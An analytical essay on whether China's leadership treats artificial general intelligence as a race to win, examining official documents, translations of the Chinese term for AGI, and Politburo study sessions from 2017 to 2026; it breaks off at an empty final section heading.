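# Does China's leadership see AGI as a race to win?

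## The question and who speaks for Beijing

China's government has treated artificial intelligence as a national priority since at least 2017, and Chinese companies build some of the strongest AI models outside the United States. Specialists disagree about what the country's leaders want from AI, especially whether they are trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, before America does. Some think Beijing puts applications first. Kyle Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution scholar, told a US House committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to speed up a wide range of industries and services. Others think AGI is already a state goal. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an article from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, puts AGI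 among the top priorities of the Communist Party's technology planners. Zilan Qian takes a third position in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for convinced that AGI is near and will change everything.

Much American policy assumes one of these answers. In The Wire China, the AI governance researchers Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke note reports that the Biden administration restricted chip exports partly to secure an AGI lead over China, and that commissions and think tanks have urged Washington to set up a Manhattan Project for AGI. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes a common argument in conversations about AI safety, that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. Many people who defend American strategy to Thompson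 this way begin by saying they are not China experts.

Nobody in the dispute denies that the leadership cares about AI. Rebecca Arcesati, of the German research institute MERICS, writes that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thompson interviewed, calls it "far and away the technology they care the most about". The disagreement is about AGI, and some of it comes from people using that term differently.

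### AGI, superintelligence and frontier models

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* defines it in nearly the same way. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly everything. A frontier model is a general model at or near the best capability anyone has reached so far. A company may try to build one simply because its customers will leave if it falls behind, so the effort doesn't show that the company is pursuing AGI.

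Some definitions of AGI assume that getting there first matters, and whether Beijing believes this is a large part of the question. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, the most common formulation defines AGI as the point at which AI matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, "thereby creating crucial strategic advantages" for whoever reaches it first.

Zeng Yi, an AI ethics scholar at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, described AGI in China Daily as an "information processing tool" that approaches or reaches human intelligence, and superintelligence as something like a living entity that is conscious and harder to control. Someone who uses the terms this way could consistently want AGI and fear superintelligence. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", so even an official document that uses it may not be about human-level AI at all.

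### Belief, aim and action

"Seeing AGI as a race to win" bundles together three things that a government might do separately.

The first is leaders' belief that AGI is near and will be decisive. A leader who expects AGI in 2060 has no reason to sprint now, and one who expects it soon but thinks every large country will have it a few months later has little more. Doubts that AGI will be decisive are common outside China too. Sheehan told Thompson that nuclear security specialists have a hard time accepting that superintelligence would let one country knock out another's nuclear forces. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security, examines how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI develops, and if either could lose power, AGI is not a guaranteed prize.

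Racing also means aiming to reach AGI first, and a developer can want AGI but accept second place. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics thinks Chinese firms are more serious about AGI than most observers believe. Yet he told Thompson that the labs see themselves as fast followers, happy to let American companies do the hard work on alignment and security and then build on it.

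Action means committing resources in line with both the belief and the aim. In early 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk published a debate on the whole question between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". Its editors said they would change their minds if the government or major investors started "radically centralizing resources" while also changing their tone in public. Large budgets alone don't meet that condition. China's state semiconductor fund raised $47 billion in its third round, but as the Skeptic says, narrower economic or military worries would justify that sum just as well as a race to AGI.

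The State Council's 2017 AI plan shows how much the three can differ. In it, China's cabinet aimed to make the country the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. But according to the Skeptic, the government's priorities in those years were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation, and its much-advertised AI "megaproject" spent about $300 million on dozens of small research projects. So the leadership wanted to lead in AI, but it gave no sign of thinking AGI was near and spent far less than such a belief would call for. Strictly, the plan may not even pass the test of aim, since leading in AI is a different goal from reaching AGI first. The Jamestown Foundation article treats a phrase in the plan about general AI "mathematical models and theory" as an early AGI target. Even if that is right, a line in a research agenda is evidence only of an aim.

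Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke (2025) answer no on all three counts. They say that most influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, that the top leaders have not made it a national target, and that there is no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project. Their evidence on belief is the weakest of the three because it concerns the advisers, whose views are only a clue to what the leaders think.

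### Who counts as the leadership

In another essay, *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises anyone who wants to know how strongly China believes in AGI to ask first what they mean by AGI and "who do you mean by China?" Shanghai has an "AGI Bar", and a community wiki called "Way to AGI" has drawn more than two million visitors. Qian found two articles about AGI as a concept among the wiki's hundreds of documents, and much of the rest teaches people how to make money from chatbots. None of this is evidence of what the state intends.

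The intentions that matter are those of the people who can commit the state's resources. Xi Jinping heads the Party, the state and the armed forces. The Politburo around him had 24 members when the Party chose it in October 2022, and its seven-member Standing Committee makes the most important decisions. The Central Committee, which has about 200 full members and usually meets once a year, issues the Party's formal decisions. The State Council, under Premier Li Qiang, turns them into government policy. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who also sits on the Standing Committee, leads the Central Science and Technology Commission, so his remarks on AI matter more than most.

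Below this level, the state is large and its parts have different aims. Ministries such as the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology write their own plans and run their own funding rounds. The city of Beijing and the provinces of Anhui and Guangdong have announced AGI initiatives. State-backed institutes pursue AGI by name, including the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with backing from the city government and the science ministry. A provincial AGI plan shows that the central government tolerates such plans and perhaps likes them, but it may also show that the province wants data centres and start-ups.

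Chinese companies are not part of the leadership. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes them as constrained and prodded by the Party-state but not fully driven by Beijing's bureaucrats. It also notes that scholars' ideas make their way up into policy. In April 2025, for example, Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo on AI at a study session, a meeting at which an expert speaks and Xi then gives a speech. Zheng's published views give outsiders some idea of what the leaders heard, but not of what they thought of it.

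Writers on both sides of the debate mix up these layers. In a report on Wuhan's AI development, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes AGI as DeepSeek's aim and as a goal shared by other companies, institutes "and the national government". ChinaTalk quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, naming AGI as the company's goal, but the claim about the national government needs separate evidence.

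### Ranking the sources

Students of Chinese politics have long sorted documents by how close their authors are to power. Rush Doshi collected Party texts from China, Hong Kong and Taiwan for *The Long Game*, his book on Chinese grand strategy, and, according to a review in Diplomatic Courier, graded them by quality and proximity to power. For documents on AI, a reasonable order from most to least authoritative is as follows.

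1. Xi's speeches and the decisions of the Central Committee. These come out of long drafting and coordination, a process of several years for the Party's larger assessments, as The Asan Forum's *The Persistent, Soaring Ambitions of Xi Jinping's "New Era"* explains, so they reflect more than one person's mood.
2. State Council documents, such as the August 2025 opinions that set out the AI+ programme for spreading AI through the economy. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 belongs at the top of this level or slightly above it, because the Central Committee first issues recommendations for it and the national legislature then adopts it. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) describes it as "a central orienting document".
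3. Ministry and provincial plans, which bind fewer officials but often contain the budgets and targets that higher documents leave out.
4. Party journals and newspapers, chiefly *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, and the *People's Daily*.
5. Scholars, including the heads of state-backed institutes.
6. Company executives.

This order is a rule of thumb, and it works least well at the fourth level, where the author and the outlet can carry different weight. Gao Wen, who runs the state-backed Pengcheng Lab and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* in February 2025 that AI is a "strategic commanding height" in competition between great powers, which is a scholar's opinion in a Party newspaper. The same paper prints commentaries under the pseudonym Zhong Sheng, which the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reads as an official diplomatic voice. Experts can differ over a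 single article. In November 2026, *Qiushi* carried a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, while other readers may take it for the journal's own view.

Executives come last for a reason beyond their distance from power. The author of Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, who has sat in many dialogues between Chinese and Western experts, reports that company remarks on AGI are frequently personal views, because the firms often have no shared definition of it. Zhu Song-Chun, who directs the Beijing institute for AGI, said in an interview reproduced there that most company people who talk about AGI use the word to raise funds and attract attention. (Zhu has a rival theory of AGI to promote, so some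 discount applies.)

The Jamestown Foundation article makes its case partly by moving between levels. Its evidence that the Party-state regards general intelligence as attainable and necessary includes a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is a certainty. It also credits Xi's 2018 speech on AI with AGI ambitions while conceding that Xi never used the term. The provincial and institutional programmes it documents are real and need to be addressed, but they sit at the third level and below. Chan cites stronger evidence, the 2017 plan and AI+, which are both State Council policies. But the government called for exploring pathways towards 通用人工智能 in the Five-Year Plan adopted a month before Chan's testimony, and Qian argues that the surrounding text makes "AGI" the natural reading. A call to explore AGI falls far short of a commitment to win a race, but it does make a flat "not the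 goal" seem too simple.

### The limits of public evidence

The Politburo deliberates in secret, and outsiders see only what its members decide to release, in language that professional drafters have worked on. Zhao Shukai, a veteran of rural policy who spent decades among those drafters, describes their work in *Ghostwriters of Reform* as dancing in shackles. A new phrase in a plan could reflect Xi's own conviction, a ministry's successful lobbying or a drafter's compromise between two departments, and the published text rarely shows which.

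Readouts, the official summaries of meetings, give even less detail. After Xi and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported an agreement to keep people involved in military decisions. The Chinese government's account is brief and adds little, as jacquesthibs found. A reader with only that account would know much less about what the two men discussed, and there is no American account of meetings inside the Party to compare with the Chinese one.

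Slogans pose a different problem because they can be read in several ways. RAND researchers who study *tifa*, the Party's set phrases, explain that leaders use them to direct the bureaucracy, and that tracking how they change is one of the better ways to follow decisions from outside. But a phrase that must guide every ministry and province has to be broad, and people lower down interpret it to suit their own goals. Qian finds that state-backed labs interpret AI+, which appears to be a programme about applications, in ways that justify research aimed at AGI. When Xi told the Politburo in 2025 to seize the initiative in AI and win the advantage, officials could have taken this as an instruction about chips, robots, software exports or AGI.

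Silence is no easier to interpret. Chinese officials say little about AGI in public, and Geopolitechs describes foreign experts resorting to guesses, including that China has a hidden Manhattan Project. The silence could equally reflect indifference, caution or concealment. Qian thinks it wrong to gauge China's determination by whether AGI appears in policy documents or corporate speeches, since labs there are already automating their own programming without describing it as a step towards AGI. Of the three tests, action is the easiest for an outsider to check, because chips, money and organisation are harder to hide than opinions. Inferring belief from action is still risky, because automating programming is useful whatever one thinks about AGI.

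Conclusions also go out of date. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that confidence in China's technology and the health of its economy, two main drivers of its AI policy, had moved in opposite directions for the first time since 2017. This made Beijing's next steps harder than ever to anticipate, even for observers inside China. ChinaTalk's editors judged that the Skeptic had won their early-2025 debate, but warned that the verdict might not last. By September 2026, Thompson was reporting that the old certainty about China had weakened, and a writer in The Wire China, citing new models from the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, blamed the "not AGI-pilled" reading for the mistaken belief that Chinese labs were not focused on the frontier. The new models are good evidence about the labs but much weaker evidence about the Politburo, whose members did not build them and may want them for other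 reasons.

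## What the Chinese term for AGI means in official documents

The term 通用人工智能 appears in three central documents that people often cite when arguing about whether Beijing wants AGI: a State Council plan from 2017, a Politburo readout from April 2023 and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026. 人工智能 means artificial intelligence, and 通用 means general, common or usable for many purposes, so "artificial general intelligence" and "general-purpose AI" are both defensible translations. The second describes any system that handles many kinds of task, including existing chatbots that draft letters and fix code.

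The choice of translation can decide the argument before anyone considers spending. If the Five-Year Plan refers to human-level AI, AGI is on the national agenda, however cautiously, but if it refers to general-purpose AI, the government has expressed interest in something Chinese companies already sell. This question came up almost immediately in the discussion under *china declares agi development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum popular with AI safety researchers. One reader objected that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" was the better translation. The reply was that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan, and that five-year plans carry more weight with officials.

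### The origin of the term

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think there is little to dispute about what the Chinese term means. They told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 as a name for the concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised as "AGI" in the early 2000s. Goertzel later admitted that he preferred Wang's word order, "general artificial intelligence", but kept "AGI" because he feared people would misconstrue the initials GAI. Hannas and Chang added that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

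This shows that the Chinese phrase was intended to include human-level AI, and that Americans didn't read that meaning into it. It doesn't establish what every official means by the phrase now, because the meanings of words change. In a slide deck on the state of the 通用人工智能 industry, CCID (2025), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, measures the industry's growth by the market for large language models. It was evidently using the term for products that people could already buy.

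Many people also use the English abbreviation "AGI" loosely. The "Way to AGI" wiki, for example, includes lessons on making money from chatbots. If Chinese writers treat the Chinese and English terms as equivalent, those who use one loosely probably use the other loosely too.

### The 2017 plan

The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, 2017) contains 通用人工智能 once, in a box of basic research topics, as the last of five items under the heading of big data intelligence. The Jamestown Foundation article translates the item as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", which sounds like the start of a state AGI programme, and presents it as part of the plan's definition of new-generation AI. The standard English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), has "data-driven common AI data models and theories",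 which sounds like a request for shared tools. (The second "data" is a mistake, as the Chinese word there means "mathematical".)

The rest of the document supports the less dramatic reading. It uses 通用 elsewhere for general-purpose chips and common software. The targets for 2030 include breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence, but 通用人工智能 is not among the targets for 2020, 2025 or 2030, or in the description of the plan's flagship research project. The term does appear in a list of research topics, but the list doesn't define it. The Jamestown Foundation article also seems inconsistent on this point, since it later says that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term.

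The article's other evidence from 2017 is a call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In machine learning, generalisation ordinarily means performing well on examples that were not in a system's training data. Engineers also want this from narrow systems, such as face recognition.

The plan's human-level ambitions are clearer in a different passage, where the State Council calls for "hybrid enhanced intelligence" whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level. The drafters used this term, rather than the one for AGI, to describe systems that combine people with machines. The corresponding research topics begin with keeping a human in the loop.

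### The Politburo's line of April 2023

On 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo met to discuss the economy. The readout, reported in English in state broadcaster CGTN's *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023), includes a single sentence on "general artificial intelligence". It urges officials to attach importance to developing the technology, create an environment for innovation and pay attention to preventing risks. The sentence comes just after passages on electric vehicles, charging points and the power grid.

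*Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post by Fynn Heide for the research organisation GovAI, identified this as the first Politburo readout to promote 通用人工智能. The readout is therefore important evidence of attention at the very top, but poor evidence of what the leaders had in mind. Heide notes that *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper that explains the Party's economic policy, quoted the Politburo's line and defined the term as "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That definition doesn't include human-level performance, though "autonomy" and "creativity" imply more than a versatile tool.

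A brokerage note published the same day, *政治局会议有哪些值得关注？* ("What deserves attention in the Politburo meeting?", 2023), gave Chinese investors a different explanation. It defines the term as "AGI", meaning machines that think like people and can do many kinds of work as people do. But it then treats the term as a reason to invest in smarter products, recommending seven sectors to watch, including smart cars, smart home appliances and smart care for the elderly. If professional readers in China could switch between these two meanings within a few pages, it would be rash to assume that the Politburo's drafters had settled on one.

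### One sentence in the Five-Year Plan

According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, the term did not appear in another major national policy document until March 2026. If so, the State Council's AI+ opinions of August 2025 did not use it. *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the consultancy Trivium China, calls the 2026 sentence the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. This is true only if one translates the 2017 phrase as something other than AGI, because the same six characters are in both plans.

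The sentence is in chapter 12 of the plan, in a section on models and algorithms. After encouraging innovation in several technologies, the drafters add a short clause, which two specialists have put into English differently:

- The Chinese, in Xinhua's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*: 探索通用人工智能发展路径
- Qian's essay: "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence"
- Johanna Costigan, co-editor of DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan: "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI"

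Qian's wording implies that the Chinese state is looking for a way to build something that doesn't yet exist and might change everything, while Costigan's implies that it is looking for useful tools. Costigan argues that "general" in the Chinese term describes what the tool can be used for, whereas American definitions of AGI usually stress human-like intelligence. Experts in the same forum disagree. Paul Triolo, one of the four translators behind "common AI" in 2017, writes there that the new plan's drafters even want to "explore" the development of artificial general intelligence.

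Both renderings also contain the word "toward", which has no counterpart in the Chinese. The clause literally reads "explore general AI development path". A development path can lead to something nobody has built, but it can also be a course for developing something that already exists, as when officials discuss a development path for an industry. Trivium China's translation, "development paths for general artificial intelligence", keeps this ambiguity.

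Qian accepts that "general-purpose AI" was a safe reading of 通用人工智能 in 2017 but argues that it no longer is. In the 2026 plan, the drafters call for exploring a route to 通用人工智能, and in the next sentence they call for general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific models to develop in parallel. Qian thinks this puts AGI and general-purpose models on separate tracks. If 通用人工智能 meant only general-purpose AI, the government would be looking for a route to something it treats as already available.

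This is the best textual argument anyone has made for the human-level reading, but it doesn't rule out the alternative. The drafters contrast general-purpose models with industry-specific ones. In that sentence 通用 plainly means "general-purpose", and it may mean the same in the sentence before. A document can also mention a field and its products side by side without contrasting them. AI Safety in China reads the same two sentences in nearly the opposite way, taking the support for both kinds of model as a further sign of the plan's caution about AGI.

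Qian's second argument is that the wording follows how Chinese scientists were already describing the path to AGI. For example, the plan encourages work on swarm intelligence, and Ya-qin Zhang of Tsinghua University had connected swarms of AI agents with collective intelligence in a 2025 speech on AGI. Qian also links the pairing of general and industry models to a 2024 proposal by Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, to reach AGI by fusing generalist and specialist abilities. The plan's wording does resemble the scientists' ideas, but officials had already used both phrases. Swarm intelligence was one of the main headings of the 2017 plan, and in June 2025 the industry ministry was telling its units to coordinate general and industry-specific large models, according to a readout quoted in the Jamestown Foundation article.

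An older local document better supports Qian's reading. In May 2023 the city of Beijing published measures that included "exploring new paths" to 通用人工智能 (探索通用人工智能新路径), almost the same wording as in the later national plan. The city meant research on embodied and brain-inspired systems, which Heide describes as work on alternative paradigms for general AI. A "path" there was a research route to something more general than existing models. If the national drafters borrowed the phrase, they probably kept that meaning. The most likely reading of the 2026 sentence is therefore that it refers to AI beyond today's large models, though the wording doesn't specify how far beyond or whether that means human-level AI.

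### How much "explore" commits the state to

Sceptics can accept Qian's reading of the term and still argue that "exploring" AGI does not amount to racing towards it. Trivium China reads "exploring" as a hedge. In its view, Beijing is not yet convinced that scaling up current methods is the only route to more general AI, and may be reluctant to tie national strategy to a contested concept. AI Safety in China finds that the phrase implies neither a near-term timeline nor confidence in any single approach. Costigan points out in the DigiChina forum that the government's 2026 work report, which covers the year's tasks, does not mention AGI. Qian largely agrees about "exploring", and describes "racing" towards AGI as something Beijing might decide to do in future.

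The plan's other verbs support the sceptics. For semiconductors, machine tools, basic software and a few other technologies, the plan calls for "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) and "decisive breakthroughs" (决定性突破). Officials are to implement the AI+ programme in full (全面实施) and seize the commanding heights (抢占制高点) of AI's industrial applications. The plan also uses the verb 探索, "explore", for more modest aims, such as offshore computing facilities, "sandbox" regulation for new industries, and spring and autumn holidays for schoolchildren.

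A defender of the human-level reading could answer that nobody can order a decisive breakthrough when nobody knows the method, so "explore" is simply the right verb for basic research. There is something to this. But commercial fusion power is unproven too, and the plan has the state pushing fusion, along with quantum technology and brain-computer interfaces, to become "new economic growth points". 通用人工智能 is not on that list, although embodied AI is. In the very section that contains the AGI sentence, the drafters also call for faster breakthroughs (加快突破) in AI's basic theory and core technologies. They had a strong verb to hand for AI research and did not attach it to AGI. (A laboratory that wanted to build AGI could still do a great deal under the heading of basic theory.)

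By the tests of belief, aim and action, the sentence is therefore modest evidence of an aim. It has no deadline or budget, and it contains nothing about getting there before the United States.

### Superintelligence

Chinese writers call superintelligence 超级智能 or 超级人工智能. Searching for these terms can mislead as badly as searching for AGI. The characters 超级智能 appear in the 2017 plan, but in an item about computing facilities, which DigiChina translates as "large-scale super intelligent computing support environments". The plan lists it beside supercomputing centres among the platforms to build. Neither term appears in the Politburo's sentence of April 2023 or in the main chapters on industry, science and AI in the 2026 Five-Year Plan.

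None of the central Party or State Council documents cited in this dispute adopts superintelligence as a goal. Such a document would have strengthened the Jamestown Foundation article's case, but the article instead quotes Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, as saying that "the ultimate goal is ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

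## What Xi Jinping and the Politburo have said at home, 2024 to 2026

Xi Jinping has led two Politburo study sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. The second came after ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and specialists have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Matthew Johnson, in a Jamestown Foundation article, called it a "tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon". Kristy Loke, writing in a DigiChina forum the following week, thought it confirmed that China expects to compete with the United States by adopting AI widely rather than by racing to AGI. Both were working from a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, which is about a page long and does not use the term AGI.

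### How a study session works

At a study session (集体学习), the Politburo spends about two hours on one topic. Hu Jintao set up the format after becoming Party leader in 2002, and the topics follow the leader's priorities, according to an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk. Party staff pick an expert and revise the lecture with them until it suits the leader. A professor who spoke on historical materialism in 2013 said the preparation took over three months, and there can be as many as three dress rehearsals. The members discuss the lecture, and Xi gives a speech. Some sessions have no outside expert. In January 2024, for example, four Politburo members gave talks on high-quality development and two more submitted written remarks, according to the official list on People's Daily Online.

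Politburo study sessions are so heavily rehearsed that they are unlikely to show leaders changing their minds. A ChinaTalk contributor thinks they mostly settle and publicize a view Xi already holds. Some sessions have preceded action. The industry ministry's 2021 guidelines on blockchain quoted Xi's remarks at a 2019 session, and a July 2023 session on military governance preceded a purge that removed nine generals that December.

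The public usually learns about a Politburo study session from a Xinhua report a day later. The report mentions the lecturer in a sentence or two, without describing the content of the lecture, and the rest paraphrases Xi. *Qiushi* sometimes prints Xi's speech itself months later.

Lower-ranking officials then have to show that they have got the message, a ritual called *biaotai* (表态), or declaring where one stands. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* reports that leaders in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong held special meetings about the April 2025 session within days. Wang Hao, Zhejiang's Party secretary, promised to build "a new computing power system" and speed up AI+ projects. Within about a month, Fujian's drug regulator had reprinted the readout in a study booklet for its Party members. Provincial leaders have good reason to work out what Xi wants, so their responses are a useful check on outsiders'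 interpretations. Wang took the session, perhaps selectively, as an instruction about computing capacity and applications.

Technology takes up more of the Politburo's agenda than it used to. Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026) classes roughly a quarter of the current Politburo's sessions as being about technology, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023. That count looks generous, because a quarter of the 24 sessions held by then is six, and People's Daily Online lists only four that are plainly about technology: basic research, new energy, AI and future industries. A fifth, on online content, arguably qualifies. The list also omits the 13th session, which must have taken place between late February and late May 2024. The whole increase amounts to two or three sessions out of 24.

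### The 2018 baseline

The Politburo held its first AI session on 31 October 2018, four years before ChatGPT, with a lecture by Gao Wen. Xi described AI as "a key strategic lever" for seizing the initiative in global technological competition, in Johnson's translation. He told scientists to venture bravely into the "uncharted zones" of the frontier and look for "transformative, disruptive breakthroughs". He also wanted AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. He did not mention AGI, at least in the published account.

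Xi was using competitive language well before ChatGPT, so its presence in his later speeches need not be a reaction to ChatGPT or to American talk of an AGI race. The 2018 wording on research was bolder than that of the April 2025 readout, which doesn't mention uncharted zones or disruptive breakthroughs. This fits poorly with Johnson's account of the 2025 session as the culmination of a seven-year movement towards AGI.

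### From the Third Plenum to DeepSeek

In July 2024 the Central Committee's Third Plenum issued a decision on reform, one of the most authoritative kinds of document the Party produces. It lists AI as a strategic industry, alongside aerospace, new energy and quantum technology. It also instructs officials to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety", as Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, translate it in the DigiChina forum. The decision does not mention AGI. Nine months later, a ChinaTalk contributor found that little had come of the safety instruction apart from the new China AI Safety and Development Association, which looked mostly like a place to talk to foreigners.

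DeepSeek's models then brought AI companies to Xi's personal attention. On 17 February 2025 Xi met in Beijing with the heads of private companies, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The meeting was about private business in general. Other guests made electric cars, phones and animal feed, and Xi talked about market access, credit and unpaid bills. Liang says openly that DeepSeek's goal is AGI, but his invitation does not show that Xi approves of that goal.

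### The readout of April 2025

The AI session of 25 April 2025 was probably a response to DeepSeek too. ChinaTalk's contributor points out that if staff started organising it in January, it would have been ready by April after a few months of preparation. The session also came about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, roughly as long as the leadership took to hold its first AI session after the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. If the leadership had thought it was in a sprint, it might have moved faster the second time.

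The three parts of Xinhua's headline are self-reliance, an orientation towards applications, and healthy, orderly development. In the opening paragraph, Xi calls for using the "new whole-nation system", the Party's term for concentrating state, company and research resources on a chosen technology. He also wants China to be "strongly oriented toward applications" (突出应用导向), in CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The 2018 readout had similar but less prominent phrases about needs and problems. ChinaTalk's contributor thinks the new wording implies more interest in spreading existing technology than in creating new technology.

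Readers who see a race quote a different phrase, 占领先机、赢得优势, from further down. Translators have handled it in several ways:

- CSET: "seize this critical moment and win superiority"
- CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington: "take the lead and gain an advantage"
- Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*: "seize opportunities and gain an advantage"
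- Johnson: "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage"

先机 means an early chance that goes to whoever moves first. The translators added "critical" and "decisive". "Decisive" is a large addition because the belief that the first to reach AGI gains a decisive advantage is what is in dispute. The original does imply that moving early brings an advantage.

The phrase is also only half a sentence. Xi's full point is that if China wants this advantage, it must make breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. He then asks for stronger basic research, advanced chips, basic software, and a system of hardware and software that China controls itself. Just before this he concedes that China still has weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. (The concession is in the Chinese text and in CSIS's translation, but CSET's English version leaves it out.)

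In the April readout, Xi ties the advantage to research and chips. He discusses applications in the next paragraph, where he talks about China's data, industry and huge market. This is a problem for Loke's argument in the DigiChina forum that Beijing thinks it can win the competition through adoption. Loke cites the "four orientations" (四个面向) that Xi set for science in 2020 as evidence that economic value comes first, but that doesn't settle the question, since the first orientation is toward the frontier of world science and technology.

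Johnson's case that Xi tacitly endorsed AGI takes more steps. The readout refers to "new-generation AI", a term from the State Council's 2017 plan. Johnson holds that the plan defined the term to include general intelligence, but it contains no such definition. He also notes that Xi asked for breakthroughs in theory and for control of everything from chips to software just after DeepSeek's R1 model had made the frontier look reachable for a Chinese company. This last step depends on timing. Johnson never quotes the phrase about applications, although it is in Xinhua's headline. He would answer that applications and frontier research support each other in Beijing's strategy, so emphasizing one doesn't detract from the other. That may well be true, and it is a fair objection to calling the speech purely application-first, but it doesn't show that Xi's general demand for better research was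 a decision to build AGI.

Several other readers thought the speech was mainly about dependence on foreign technology. The newsletter Sinocism read the sentence on advantage as more bad news in China for Nvidia, the American chip designer. The Politburo had met on the economy earlier the same day and discussed "external shocks". Jamestown Foundation's *Stabilization and 'Struggle'* treats the AI session as an extension of that meeting, part of an effort to withstand being cut off from American technology. Paul Triolo, in the DigiChina forum, also starts with chips but comes closer to describing a race. He sums up the mood of Chinese leaders as "Game on for AI supremacy". He thinks they increasingly suspect that Washington means to reach AGI first and use it against them, and that they probably see falling behind as an existential threat.

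The emphasis on dependence fits the readout best, because most of what Xi tells officials to do to gain the advantage would make China less reliant on foreign suppliers. Triolo's further point about what the leaders suspect of Washington is plausible, but it draws on Triolo's background knowledge, since Xi doesn't mention the United States in the readout.

### What was missing in April 2025

Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since earlier Party messages, and noted in the DigiChina forum that the readout has nothing on generative AI, large language models, reasoning models, agents, AGI or superintelligence. The choice of lecturer also suggests little interest in large models, if Party staff choose lecturers to say what Xi wants to hear. Zheng Nanning is an older researcher in computer vision and pattern recognition who has his own ideas about how general intelligence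 might come about, and Geopolitechs credits him with starting a well-known Chinese contest for self-driving vehicles. Party staff could have found someone much closer to the work on large models.

The absence of large models from the readout doesn't mean that Xi was unaware of them or uninterested, since days after the session he visited a Shanghai incubator for companies that build them. But the visit is weak evidence of his views on AGI. The official headline about it was that Shanghai should hurry to become a globally influential centre of innovation.

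Johanna Costigan read Xi's call for AI to lead a "paradigm shift" in scientific research as an indirect sign of support for AGI. AI researchers abroad use that phrase for leaps in capability, and Costigan thinks it is catching on in the Party. Costigan concluded that policymakers seemed "tacitly supportive" of AGI, provided that whatever ends up being called AGI is economically useful and has basic safeguards. Costigan may be right about their attitude, but the phrase is weak evidence for it, because in the readout it refers to a change in how scientists work when they have AI to help them. ChinaTalk's contributor also reads it that way.

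According to the readout, Xi said AI brings "unprecedented" opportunities along with "unprecedented risks and challenges", and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called this Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date. Wagner and Zhou, also writing for DigiChina, noted that the readout gave risk a whole paragraph, when such documents normally give it a sentence or two, but that Xi gave no example of a risk. Existing Chinese rules deal mainly with political content, privacy and bias, while some standards bodies and security experts have started to discuss threats to human survival. The speech is compatible with either concern. Since Xi wants emergency response systems for AI, he presumably thinks it could do serious damage, but he could think that without believing AGI is near.

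The last paragraph of the readout is about other countries. Loke and Singer both quote Xi as calling AI a "global public good", but the Chinese phrase, 国际公共产品, means "*international* public good". ChinaTalk's contributor thinks the difference is deliberate, because "international" leaves room for good terms for friendly countries, whereas something "global" would be for everyone. The paragraph concentrates on helping the Global South build its technological capacity. If the contributor is right, Xi was thinking partly about competition for foreign users, and a country can do well in that competition without having the best model.

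### From November 2025 to December 2026

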